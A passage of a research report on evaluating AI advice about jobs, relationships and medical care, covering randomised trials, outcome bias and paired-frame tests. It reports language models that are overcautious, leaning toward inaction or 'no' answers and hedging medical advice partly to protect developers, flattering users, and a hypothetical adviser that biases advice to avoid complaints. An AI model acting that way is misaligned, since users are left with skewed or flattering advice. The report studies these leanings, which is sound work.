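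The same kind of data could test an AI adviser without giving anyone its advice. Suppose an AI system had read each participant's answers before the toss and privately recorded whether it would recommend leaving or staying. If heads made people happier where the system favoured leaving and less happy where it favoured staying, the system could tell who would benefit from leaving. If heads had the same effect in both groups, its recommendations would be no better than a coin toss, however sensible they sounded. Since so few people followed the coin, such a test would need far more participants than Levitt had.

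### Who replied, and what else the coin did

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they can become different if some people stop replying. Levitt's six-month estimates for important questions use 2,874 responses from 8,026 coin tosses, partly because he ended the study before some surveys were due.

Levitt used the friends' reports to check who hadn't replied. Among people whose friend answered the six-month survey about an important question, 75% of those who had followed the coin also replied themselves, compared with 68% of those who hadn't. This difference makes the coin look more influential than it was, and Levitt estimates that it could account for 25–30% of the coin's apparent effect on important decisions at six months.

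Reply rates also varied with happiness. Of the people who had made a change, 82% replied if their friend considered them happier than average and 69% if not. For those who hadn't made a change, the figures were 69% and 64%. So even a survey sent to everybody may record successful changes more reliably than failed ones, though the samples are small enough for chance to explain the pattern. Levitt calculates that this pattern would exaggerate the simple comparison between people who changed and people who didn't by about 20%. It would also inflate the randomised estimate, because more people changed after heads, but by a rough calculation only about 0.2 of the 2.15 points would come from this.

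It would be more damaging if people replied mainly when they were happy after heads or unhappy after tails. The friends' reports show no sign of this, but at six months the check covers only 478 people, so a moderate bias could have gone undetected.

The coin toss may also have affected happiness directly, not only through the decision. Someone who stayed after the toss came up "leave" might feel for months that she had lost her nerve, while the same result might encourage someone who was going to leave regardless. Even small direct effects matter because the calculation divides them by a small number. If getting heads made everyone 0.05 points happier whatever they did, it would add 0.05 / 0.112, or about 0.45 points, to the overall estimate, and about 0.7 points to the estimate for leaving a job.

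This assumption is easier to accept for a coin than for an AI adviser, which can also help people carry out whatever they decide.

### An average of zero

Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, came much closer to following up everyone in their trial. About 95% of the 2,302 participants completed the second session two to three weeks later. Dropout was similar in all nine conditions, so missing replies are unlikely to explain the results.

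In eight of the nine conditions, participants discussed a personal problem with the AI. These conditions covered every combination of three settings: whether the AI was instructed to follow good safety practice, whether it was instructed to give actionable advice, and whether it had access to the participant's personal details. In the ninth condition, participants talked about hobbies. Those who discussed a problem reported following advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice, though some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

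Immediately after the conversation, the people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference on the researchers' combined well-being scale was −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04. But the hobby group had received some advice too, so the trial didn't compare advice with none. The researchers also filtered out harmful replies, which 22 participants would otherwise have seen at least once. The follow-up came after two or three weeks, which gave people time to try going to bed earlier but not to find out whether leaving a job was wise.

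The average effect can also be zero because benefits and harms cancel out, as with the employees who had or lacked job offers. Luettgau and colleagues looked for such harm with two short questionnaires that doctors use to screen for depression and anxiety. In every condition, about 6–8% of people got worse by a clinically meaningful amount.

This is reassuring about the total number of people who got worse, but it can't show that the advice harmed nobody. Suppose exactly 7% got worse both with personal advice and without it. The advice may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have harmed 7% of people who would otherwise have been fine while protecting a different 7% who would otherwise have got worse. Any share of harmed people from 0 to 7% fits the results, and a larger trial would not narrow that range, because nobody can live through the same three weeks both with and without the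 advice.

Evaluators can detect some of this cancelling by dividing participants according to facts recorded beforehand. In the example at the start of this section, dividing people by whether they had an offer would show that leaving cut the risk of a bad outcome from 50% to 20% for one group and raised it to 80% for the other. But evaluators can only use facts that somebody thought to record, and anyone who tries enough divisions will find differences due to chance.

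Randomising a feature of the adviser can also help show whether that feature matters. People whose adviser had access to their personal details were more likely to report following its advice than people whose adviser did not (77.7% compared with 73.6%), and their well-being at follow-up was slightly higher. This suggests that fitting advice to the person helps a little, but even personalised advice was no better for well-being than talking about hobbies.

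### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

Hospital records let researchers follow patients who would never answer a survey. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. (This is not the team that studied home loans.) Patients who booked online with participating doctors had an even chance of being sent a link to a chatbot, typically about a day before their appointment. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and gave general medical information. The main analysis covers 11,666 visits. Patients who were sent the link used the chatbot before 17% of their visits.

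The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the chatbot's statements in 1,192 exchanges by whether they recommended a treatment or test and whether they included a caution. The chatbot added a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and recommended them without one in 7.8%. It recommended diagnostic tests without a caution in 94.5% of mentions. The chatbot usually raised these subjects itself. For example, patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58.2% of its replies.

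Chen and colleagues link this pattern to developers' fear of being sued. A patient who takes a recommended drug and falls ill can blame the chatbot, whereas patients and the health system bear the cost of a needless test. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among their aims. The researchers also sent the patients' opening messages to six other models. All six recommended tests without caution in at least 92% of mentions, but did so for medicines in 10% to 56%, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues argue that the differences must come from design choices, since the medical evidence is the same for every developer.

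The argument is persuasive about how strongly models warn people, but it doesn't establish why they do. A good doctor who couldn't examine a patient might also suggest tests and hesitate over antibiotics. GPT-4o's high score for recommending medicines is also partly due to the classification. It often wrote phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe", which the researchers counted as recommendations without caution.

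The care patients received during the visits changed in the same direction as the advice. Overall, 87% of visits led to a prescription and 23% included a test. The table shows the chatbot's effect on such rates, in percentage points. "Following" here means using the chatbot, whether or not the patient agreed with it.

| Outcome | Effect of offering | Effect of following |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
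| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Another visit to the hospital within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

Prescribing fell more among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, and prescriptions for traditional Chinese medicine fell most among doctors who had prescribed it most before the trial. Spending on medicines fell a little, but total spending did not clearly change.

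The figures for following are roughly those for offering divided by 0.17, and they apply only to the kind of patient who opens such a link. These patients were more often young, male and employed. The division also assumes that the offer had no effect on the other 83%. But the hospital sent a separate message encouraging patients to use the tool, which may have led some to prepare questions or consult a different chatbot. If the offer alone reduced prescriptions by one percentage point among people who never opened the link, the effect of using the chatbot would be

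(4.6 − 0.83 × 1) / 0.17 ≈ 22 points

instead of 27.

A second randomisation, of doctors, tested whether one patient's advice affected another patient's treatment. For a randomly chosen third of the doctors, no patients received the link. If the other doctors had learned from chatbot users to prescribe less, their patients without the link would also have received fewer prescriptions than patients of the unexposed third. Chen and colleagues found no such difference. This makes the comparison between patients with and without the link easier to trust, although doctors might adapt if most of their patients used a chatbot.

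### Whether the patients were better off

Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the chatbot did more good than harm. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so a reduction could well be an improvement. But the records don't show whether a patient avoided a needless antibiotic or went without one she needed. If the chatbot prevented 100 prescriptions, the trial's figures would be the same whether 90 of them were needless or 10. The extra tests may have found serious illnesses early or wasted patients' and doctors' time.

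The study has complete records of what doctors did, but not of how patients fared. The closest thing to a health outcome is the fall in return visits, which is weak evidence. The fall was only marginally significant, and it lost even that significance when the researchers allowed for similarities among visits to the same doctor. It is also ambiguous, because patients who recovered, lost faith in the hospital or went elsewhere would all look the same in the records. And two weeks is too short to reveal most of the harm from a missed diagnosis or an untreated chronic illness.

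The researchers checked the records again for October to December. Patients who had received the link visited the hospital about as often as the others, and the difference in prescriptions had disappeared. Their visits were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, which Chen and colleagues call suggestive. If the effect is real, one message about a chatbot changed people's medical care months later, but it is unclear whether the change was for better or worse.

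A survey about the consultation had a response rate of only 13%. Among patients who had received the link, 84.5% said they intended to follow the doctor's recommendations fully, compared with about 90% of the others. But only 640 patients with the link replied, against 789 patients of the same doctors without it, although the two groups had made almost the same number of visits. Suppose another 149 patients with the link would have replied if the groups had been equally willing. If all of them intended to comply fully, the 84.5% would rise to about 87%, and if none did, it would fall to about 69%. The missing replies could therefore explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. The records show no clear difference in whether patients bought the medicines or had the tests that doctors ordered, so any change in stated intentions may not have affected behaviour.

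### Comparing error rates without knowing them

Mistakes are somewhat easier to count in bail cases, because the right decision depends on only one potential outcome, what the defendant would do if released. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues report a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges either release people on a written promise or demand cash bail. An algorithm recommended one or the other based on the person's age and criminal history, and the researchers randomised whether the judge saw it.

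The court sees mistaken releases, but because of selective labels it does not see needless demands for cash bail. Random assignment gets around this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that judges decide 100 randomly assigned cases with the recommendation and another 100 without it. Let N be the unknown number of defendants in each group who would return to court if released on a promise to do so.

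| Cases | Judge doesn't see the recommendation | Judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Released and returned | 56 | 61 |
| Released and did not return (mistake) | 14 | 13 |
| Had to pay cash bail | 30 | 26 |
| Would have returned anyway, but had to pay (mistake) | N − 56 | N − 61 |
| All mistakes | N − 42 | N − 48 |

Random assignment makes N the same in both groups, apart from chance variation. Everyone who would have returned was either released or had to pay, so five more correct releases mean five fewer needless demands for cash. The recommendation therefore prevents six mistakes per 100 cases, whatever N is. The proof in the supporting information for *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* uses the same subtraction. The subtraction also works when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If a needless demand for cash is w times as bad as a mistaken release, the recommendation reduces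 the total harm by 1 + 5w.

The exact number of mistakes in each group remains unknown. N must be at least 61, because 61 people in one group returned, and at most 86, because 14 in the other did not return. Judges therefore make between 19 and 44 mistakes per 100 cases without the recommendation, and between 13 and 38 with it. These ranges overlap a great deal, but judges make six fewer mistakes per 100 cases with the recommendation whatever the value of N.

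In the interim data from the real trial, covering 1,891 cases, judges agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but their error rate did not detectably change. Replacing the judges with the algorithm would have made decisions worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have behaved well without it.

The method requires that a recommendation affect the defendant only through the judge's decision, so the defendant must not know whether the judge has seen it. This is impossible when the same person reads the advice and lives with the result. Unlike in the defendant's case, whether Ines should leave depends on both of her potential outcomes, the one if she leaves and the one if she stays. Even a perfect trial can't generally show how many people like her chose wrongly, or how much the advice changed that number.

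A similar subtraction does work for how much people lose by choosing wrongly. Let B be the average score people would get if each picked the option that was better for them. In the hypothetical trial of an AI adviser near the start of this report, people with access averaged 6.1 and people without it 5.9. If the advice affects people only through their choices, the average losses from wrong choices are B − 6.1 and B − 5.9, so access reduces the loss by 0.2 points whatever B is. But the share of the loss it removes depends on B, which the trial doesn't reveal. That share would be two-thirds if B were 6.2 and about 6% if B were 9.

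### Withholding advice at random

A developer could run cheaper trials inside an existing service by having the AI system withhold advice on randomly chosen questions. Each user would then provide cases both with and without advice. This design assumes that withholding advice on one question doesn't change how people respond to advice on the next, and a 2026 experiment casts doubt on that.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, analysed data from 455 people who each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option, saw the AI system's response, and could then change their minds. For a randomly chosen group, the system displayed "No advice available" on two of the eight questions, also chosen at random. The other group received advice on every question. On the last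 two questions, the system always recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen. Participants never learned whether they or the system had been right.

Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, 53% accepted this final advice if the system had earlier withheld some, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Among the other 340, withholding seemed to reduce acceptance slightly, from 73% to 68%, though this drop could be due to chance. The self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice, since their acceptance fell over the course of the experiment when the system never paused. Their acceptance didn't rise much after a break from advice. They also found the task less mentally demanding when the system sometimes withheld advice.

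The researchers knew which options were good because they had written the scenarios, and all the advice was sound. They therefore didn't have to use acceptance as a measure of quality, as they would with questions about jobs or partners. In the instructions, they told people that the system would advise when its input was likely to help, but it actually withheld advice at random. Users who knew this might respond differently.

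Developers would do better to randomise people instead of questions. If some users always receive advice and others never do, withholding advice on earlier questions can't affect the results of the group that receives it. Such carryover was possible in the hospital trial because Chen and colleagues randomised appointments, so a patient with several visits could have the link for one and not for the next. When they kept only each patient's first visit, the effects on overall prescribing and testing remained, but those on antibiotics and return visits were no longer statistically significant. The smaller sample may partly explain this.

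Withholding advice can also hurt people. As with exploration, a developer would have to leave the most dangerous questions out of such trials, so they couldn't show whether the system gives good advice to someone with chest pain.

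## Judging the content of advice without waiting for outcomes

An evaluator can judge whether advice was right given what the adviser could have known at the time, even without learning how the other choice would have gone. Ines's transcript contains most of what the evaluator needs: what she said about her job, what the AI system asked her, and what it recommended. The evaluator can read it the same afternoon, long before any bad result could occur.

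Let x be everything the adviser could have known about her. By this standard, recommending that she leave was right if

E[Y(leave) | x] > E[Y(stay) | x]

where E[Y(leave) | x] is the average outcome of leaving among everyone who matches x. Suppose all of these people would score 5 if they stayed, while 70% would score 7 and 30% would score 3 if they left. Leaving averages 5.8, so the adviser should recommend it, and the advice is still right for the 30% who come to regret it.

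An adviser could have known the answers to questions it failed to ask. In the example of 100 employees near the start of this report, those with a job offer gained two points by leaving and those without one lost two. An adviser that never asks about offers can average at most 5, while one that asks can reach 6. An evaluator can spot the missing question without knowing how any employee's year turned out.

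Evaluators still need evidence to estimate the averages. Randomised trials may provide it for a medicine, but for a career change it comes mostly from records and personal experience, which don't show how each person would have fared had they chosen differently. This standard therefore removes luck from the judgment, but evaluators may still not know the odds.

### Outcome bias

People find it hard to apply this standard even when they agree with it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described decisions to students, told them the probabilities the decision-maker had known, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision. In one case, a 55-year-old man could have a heart bypass that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to those who survive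 the operation, he can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with it and 10 without. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

That experiment had only 20 participants, but four others by Baron and Hershey also found the bias. So did *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), which repeated the first experiment with 692 people. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect their ratings, seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given higher average ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

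In another experiment, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. Participants also learned what the rejected option would have paid, and they rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30.

| His choice | What he got | What the other option would have paid | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | $300 | $200 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | $0 | $200 | −6.5 |
| Certain $200 | $200 | $0 | 15.1 |
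| Certain $200 | $200 | $300 | 9.3 |

In the last two rows, the man makes the same choice and receives the same money, but participants thought less of his decision when the gamble would have paid off. An evaluator who could see both of Ines's potential outcomes would know which option was better for Ines, but might judge the advice less fairly than if she had seen neither.

Outcome bias can lead people to prefer the worse decision-maker. Baron and Hershey asked students to imagine a classmate who draws cards for both of them, with each red card winning them $20 each. The classmate draws first from a mystery deck, whose mix of colours nobody knows, and then switches to an ordinary deck. Switching is sensible after a black card, which suggests the mystery deck has few red cards, but not after a red one. When the classmate drew two red cards, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate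 choose for them and 1 became less willing. When both cards were black, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

Outcomes are sometimes good evidence about the quality of a decision. If a surgeon's patient dies and nobody knows what the surgeon knew, the death is some reason to suspect a mistake. Such evidence is less useful for judging AI advice, because the transcript records what the user told the system. Outcomes also help an adviser estimate the odds in later cases, which matters more for an AI system because it will advise thousands of similar people. An evaluator can use outcomes to improve these estimates and still avoid outcome bias by grading each transcript before finding out what happened.

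Baron and Hershey suggest that people learn to judge decisions by results partly from seeing others punished for reasonable decisions that went wrong. People are mostly punished for harm that somebody noticed, so evaluators may learn to be harshest on the kinds of advice that fail visibly.

### Asking the same question in two ways

An evaluator who doesn't know the right answer to a dilemma can still catch errors by asking about it in two ways. If the answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Paired-frame tests use this method to detect omission bias, a preference for inaction that persists even when the question is reframed so that inaction leads to the opposite result.

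*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who has hit a deer and left it in agony. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have him do it. In the other, he is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who wants the deer killed will answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who opposes this will answer "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" both times is omission bias, because whether the deer is killed then depends on what the friend was already doing. Answering "yes" both times is action bias.

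A fair pair of this kind for Ines would describe a contract that ends on Friday unless she renews it, and then the same contract renewing on Friday unless she cancels it. "Should I resign?" and "I've resigned, so should I withdraw my notice?" would be a less fair pair, because somebody who has already resigned has probably thought harder about leaving and may have annoyed her manager.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes its four studies. In the first, which included 13 moral dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than 285 Americans did. The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, while people did not. Both biases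 reappeared in a second study with reworded dilemmas and in a third with everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The everyday dilemmas are closest to the questions people ask chatbots, and human participants showed neither bias on them.

Preferring inaction is different from preferring the word "no". In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. The second "no" means you should leave the call and help, so a preference for inaction can't explain it.

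An evaluator can separate the two biases by asking four questions about each dilemma. For the deer, they would produce these answers:

| What the friend is doing | Question | Answer from a model that prefers inaction | Answer from a model that prefers "no" | Answer from a model that favours killing the deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Have him kill it? | No | No | Yes |
| Waiting | Leave the deer as it is? | Yes | No | No |
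| About to kill it | Stop him? | No | No | No |
| About to kill it | Let him go ahead? | Yes | No | Yes |

Lee and colleagues asked only the kinds of question in the first and third rows, where "no" always means inaction, so their test can't distinguish the two biases. Huang (2026) makes the same criticism of yes/no tests in general and proposes independently varying the direction of the question, the order of the answers and their labels. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to label changes as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

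### How far models lean towards inaction

Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions and later added five more models. The table shows the percentage of pairs that received each pattern of answers.

| Model | "No" to both (omission bias) | "Yes" to both (action bias) | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55 | 1 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 5 | 46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45 | 2 | 53 |
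| Gemma 3 27B | 30 | 5 | 66 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27 | 8 | 64 |
| GLM-4.6 (added later) | 25 | 2 | 72 |
| DeepSeek Chat (added later) | 22 | 2 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (added later) | 18 | under 1 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17 | 1 | 82 |
| Grok 4.3 (added later) | 12 | 15 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 5 | 84 |
| GPT-4o (added later) | 6 | 9 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 23 | 71 |

Some of these contradictions may be random slips. If a model favoured one outcome but gave the wrong answer to one question in ten, it would answer "no" to both questions about 9% of the time and "yes" to both just as often. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 come close to that balance, but Gemma 3 12B clearly doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contradicted itself much less often, but 39 of its 40 contradictions favoured inaction. Gemini 2.0 Flash's contradictions more often favoured action.

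The rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues selected hard cases. They had a language model answer 657 pairs from the standpoint of five schools of moral philosophy, and kept those where at least two schools consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The original eight models showed omission bias in 30% of the selected pairs on average, but in only 17% of a random sample from all 657. Most of the thirteen models are also older or smaller than the leading systems of late 2026.

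The models had to answer in one word, whereas a chatbot advising Ines would write several paragraphs. When Lee and colleagues told the original eight models to reason step by step first, average omission bias fell from 30% to 14% and consistent answers rose from 64% to 72%. Action bias also rose, from 6% to 14%, so part of the drop in omission bias was a switch from one error to the other. Telling models to imagine the mirrored situation raised omission bias to 57%. Telling them to state a moral principle first helped on average, but it raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 49% to 90%.

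A model can also pass a paired-frame test and still give bad advice. The system described earlier minimised complaints by telling Rui to leave his girlfriend whenever the chance that leaving was better exceeded 8%. It would pass the test because it would recommend leaving however he framed the question. Paired frames detect a bias towards doing nothing, but not a bias towards a particular outcome whose failures are hard to see.

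To find that second kind of lean, an evaluator could state the odds in the question. For example, she could say that a new job will be either two points better or two points worse than the old one, then raise the chance that it is better from 0 to 100% and note where the recommendation changes. Because the possible gain and loss are equal, it should change at 50%. A system that switched at 8% or 80% would be leaning, and the evaluator would know this without complaints or follow-up surveys. But real users seldom give probabilities, and a system that handles stated odds correctly might still lean when it has to estimate them.

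### Advice to do more

Research on mental health advice seems to show the opposite of omission bias. *People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems* (Barry and Adelina, 2025) reports eight studies of how often advisers suggested starting or increasing something, such as exercise, and how often they suggested stopping or cutting back. In the first study, 240 Americans gave each fictional person an average of 2.8 suggestions to start or increase something and 0.9 to stop or cut back. In 121 real replies on Reddit, the averages were 1.9 and 0.2. Even when the researchers explained the difference and asked for things to stop before things to start, people suggested more things to start.

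People adapted their advice to the situation. They gave close friends about as many suggestions to stop things as to start them, and did the same for fictional people whose only problems were harmful habits such as gambling. GPT-4o, which wrote 800 replies, suggested starting things more often than stopping them in every condition.

In the University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025), Barry warns that such advice can make mental health feel like "an endless list of chores". The warning is plausible, but the studies didn't test whether adding things works better or worse than giving things up. An adviser may have a good reason to tell a gambler to take up running, since a new habit can fill the time previously spent gambling.

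Both leanings could affect the same piece of advice, so it is too simple to say that AI advice favours action or inaction. If an AI system told Ines to start journaling, exercise more and see a therapist, it would add to her life but leave her in the job that makes her miserable. This advice would seem active to someone who counted the suggestions but passive to someone interested only in whether she resigns. Medical advice can be similarly mixed. In the Sichuan hospital trial, the chatbot recommended tests freely but hedged about antibiotics.

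### Flattery and the opinions of experts

Evaluators can also look for claims that the conversation doesn't support. If Rui describes a quarrel and an AI system tells him that his girlfriend is "definitely gaslighting" him, the system is overconfident even if it is right, because it has heard only his side. Anthropic counts this as sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In its study of guidance conversations, an automatic grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, hold its position under pressure, praise ideas only as much as they deserved and speak frankly.

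The grader found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't, and users pushed back most often about relationships. Anthropic built these patterns of pushback into the invented scenarios it used to train newer models. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had about half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6.

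Anthropic measured the change by having the models continue the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered users. This is a demanding test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it seems to have said before. But choosing conversations in which older models had failed probably makes the newer ones look somewhat better by comparison. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, since much else changed between versions.

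Less sycophantic advice doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. A system that responded to every question about a partner by saying it had heard only one side would do well on this measure but be little help to someone who needed to leave. Agreeing with users also pushes some toward leaving and others toward staying, depending on what they want to hear.

A system can also decline to choose. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT should help users think through whether to break up with a partner, not decide for them. This is reasonable when the user knows far more about the relationship than the system does. It also leaves no recommendation to blame later. Such a system could still influence people through the considerations it raises, and yes/no tests wouldn't detect this. An evaluator could look for this influence by asking people which way they were leaning before and after the conversation,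 and comparing the shifts with those of people who thought about the same decision without the system.

Human experts can judge such conversations as a whole. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected four replies to each of 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline: the top-voted reply, another popular one, and one each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters were people who give advice in their work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, and they didn't know who had written each reply. They ranked both models' replies above the most popular Reddit replies, and the gap was wider when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 on most measures, though raters found GPT-4o slightly more inclined to please.

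These raters had an advantage over ordinary users because nobody was telling them what they hoped to hear. But their rankings for long-term benefit were forecasts, and the researchers didn't follow up with anyone who took the advice. Kumar and colleagues call the raters experts but concede that they may not technically qualify. A fitness coach can probably tell whether a training plan is realistic, but may know much less about whether it will still be helping someone in three years.

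### Whether one-sided feedback causes the leanings

Unequal feedback could explain a lean towards inaction if people complain more about harmful advice to act than about harmful advice to wait. The argument needs four premises:

1. Models acquire the lean when developers train them to be chatbots, and not earlier, when they learn to predict text.
2. Developers adjust that training in response to complaints, lawsuits or news stories about bad outcomes.
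3. Bad advice to act leads to more of these than bad advice to do nothing.
4. The lean would shrink if both kinds of mistake were equally visible.

The fourth study by Cheung and colleagues supports the first premise. It compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one with chat training, and Centaur, which researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version showed strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no", while the other two did not. Centaur's results suggest that further training doesn't create the biases by itself. Maier, one of the study's researchers, concludes that aligning the model for use as a chatbot "induced the biases", but the comparison covers only one family of models.

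The other premises are harder to support. Chat training combines example conversations, ratings and safety rules, and the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Ratings given immediately can't reflect outcomes, so unequal reporting would have to affect training in some other way, such as through a rule that a company wrote after a lawsuit. The third premise is plausible for many medicines but doubtful for break-ups like Rui's, and the fourth is untested.

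There are also several rival explanations, which predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The lean is present before chat training | Put the same questions to a model before and after chat training |
| Raters' own omission bias | Raters choose inaction in both frames | Give paired questions to the people who supply the ratings |
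| Written rules about caution | The lean grows when developers add the rules | Train copies of a model with and without them |
| Raters' taste in style | Raters prefer cautious replies only because they sound kinder or more balanced | Have raters compare replies that match in tone and length |
| One-sided feedback | The lean favours whichever mistake is harder to see | Train one copy on complaints and another on a follow-up of everybody |

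Copying from training text is a poor explanation for omission bias, at least in Llama, because the version trained only on text didn't have it. Copying is a more convincing explanation for why models advise people to do more. Barry and Adelina found the same tendency among people on Reddit and point out that GPT-4o was trained on Reddit data. No developer was penalizing those people for risky advice, so copying seems a simpler explanation than pressure to avoid complaints.

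Training can exaggerate a mild preference, so the raters' own omission bias could explain why models lean further towards inaction than people do. If 60% of raters prefer the reply that recommends doing nothing, a reward model scores that reply only about 0.4 points higher. A language model that maximised its score would then give that reply every time, not 60% of the time. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this effect but doesn't remove it. This explanation fits the everyday dilemmas less well, because people showed no omission bias there for training to exaggerate. Perhaps raters prefer more caution in a chatbot's advice than they would show themselves.

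Written rules exist, as OpenAI's statement about break-ups shows, but one-sided feedback can lead companies to adopt them. If a company tells its model to be careful about medicines because a family sued, the feedback made the model more cautious through the rule. Comparing copies of the model trained with and without the rule would show only the rule's effect, so one would also need to know why the company adopted it.

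Model size also seems to affect omission bias. In all three families where Lee and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger model had less of it, with the rate for Llama falling from 49% to 11%. Smaller models may often fail to recognise that "no" leads to opposite results in the two frames. This would fit the improvement seen with step-by-step reasoning. Ratings, rules and users' complaints are less likely to explain the difference, because a company probably uses similar ratings and rules for both sizes, and complaints are no more one-sided for the smaller one.

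The best evidence for one-sided feedback would be advice that leaned away from whichever mistake was easier to see, whether that was acting or failing to act. The hospital chatbot's advice about tests and antibiotics fits this pattern, but ordinary medical caution could explain it too. Gemini 2.0 Flash doesn't fit a simple version of the theory. Its developer, Google, presumably wants to avoid lawsuits as much as its competitors do, yet the model leaned towards action. Chat training probably contributes to omission bias in some models, but the evidence doesn't yet show that one-sided feedback is the reason. Lee and colleagues didn't study training, and Cheung and colleagues didn't separate the effects of its different parts.

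### Graders who learned from the same experience

A sceptic might reply that graders make the same mistakes as advisers. If careers advisers wrongly discourage freelancing after a few bad results, a language model trained on such people's writing will repeat the mistake when it grades advice.

Suppose leaving would be better for 60 of every 100 people in some situation, but graders believe it would be better for only 40. If the stakes are equal and nothing else distinguishes these people, the graders will mark every recommendation to leave as wrong. An adviser trained on their grades will tell all 100 to stay, which is a mistake for 60 of them, whereas telling them all to leave would have been a mistake for 40. Adding graders won't help if they all learned from the same kind of experience. Anthropic's method may be especially vulnerable to this because one copy of Claude grades another, and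 the two have presumably learned the same false beliefs.

The objection applies most when graders judge which option was better, because that is where they are most likely to repeat the adviser's mistakes. It applies less to other kinds of grading. A paired-frame test depends on logic, so a grader with badly mistaken beliefs about careers can still see that two answers conflict. Graders also need little experience of break-ups to recognise that a one-sided story can't justify a confident diagnosis of somebody's girlfriend. To notice that the adviser forgot to ask about a job offer, they need to know that offers matter, but not exactly how much.

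Researchers could measure how serious this is by asking graders to predict the results of randomised trials before publication, since a language model might have been trained on published results. These trials compare treated and untreated patients, so they show the average effects of acting and of waiting. If graders have learned from one-sided experience, they should overestimate quick, obvious side effects and underestimate the slow harm of going untreated. Errors in both directions for each kind of harm would suggest that the graders were merely uninformed.

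We can also expect less trouble with medicines because trials already exist. A model trained on thousands of them has information about what happens to untreated patients that a doctor may never get from her own practice. Very little comparable evidence exists for jobs and relationships. Levitt's coin-toss study offers one check. A researcher could ask counsellors who hadn't read it to predict how much happier undecided people would be after leaving a job. But Levitt's estimate ranges from 0.7 to 9.7 points, so this check could identify only the counsellors who wrongly expected leaving to do harm or almost no good.
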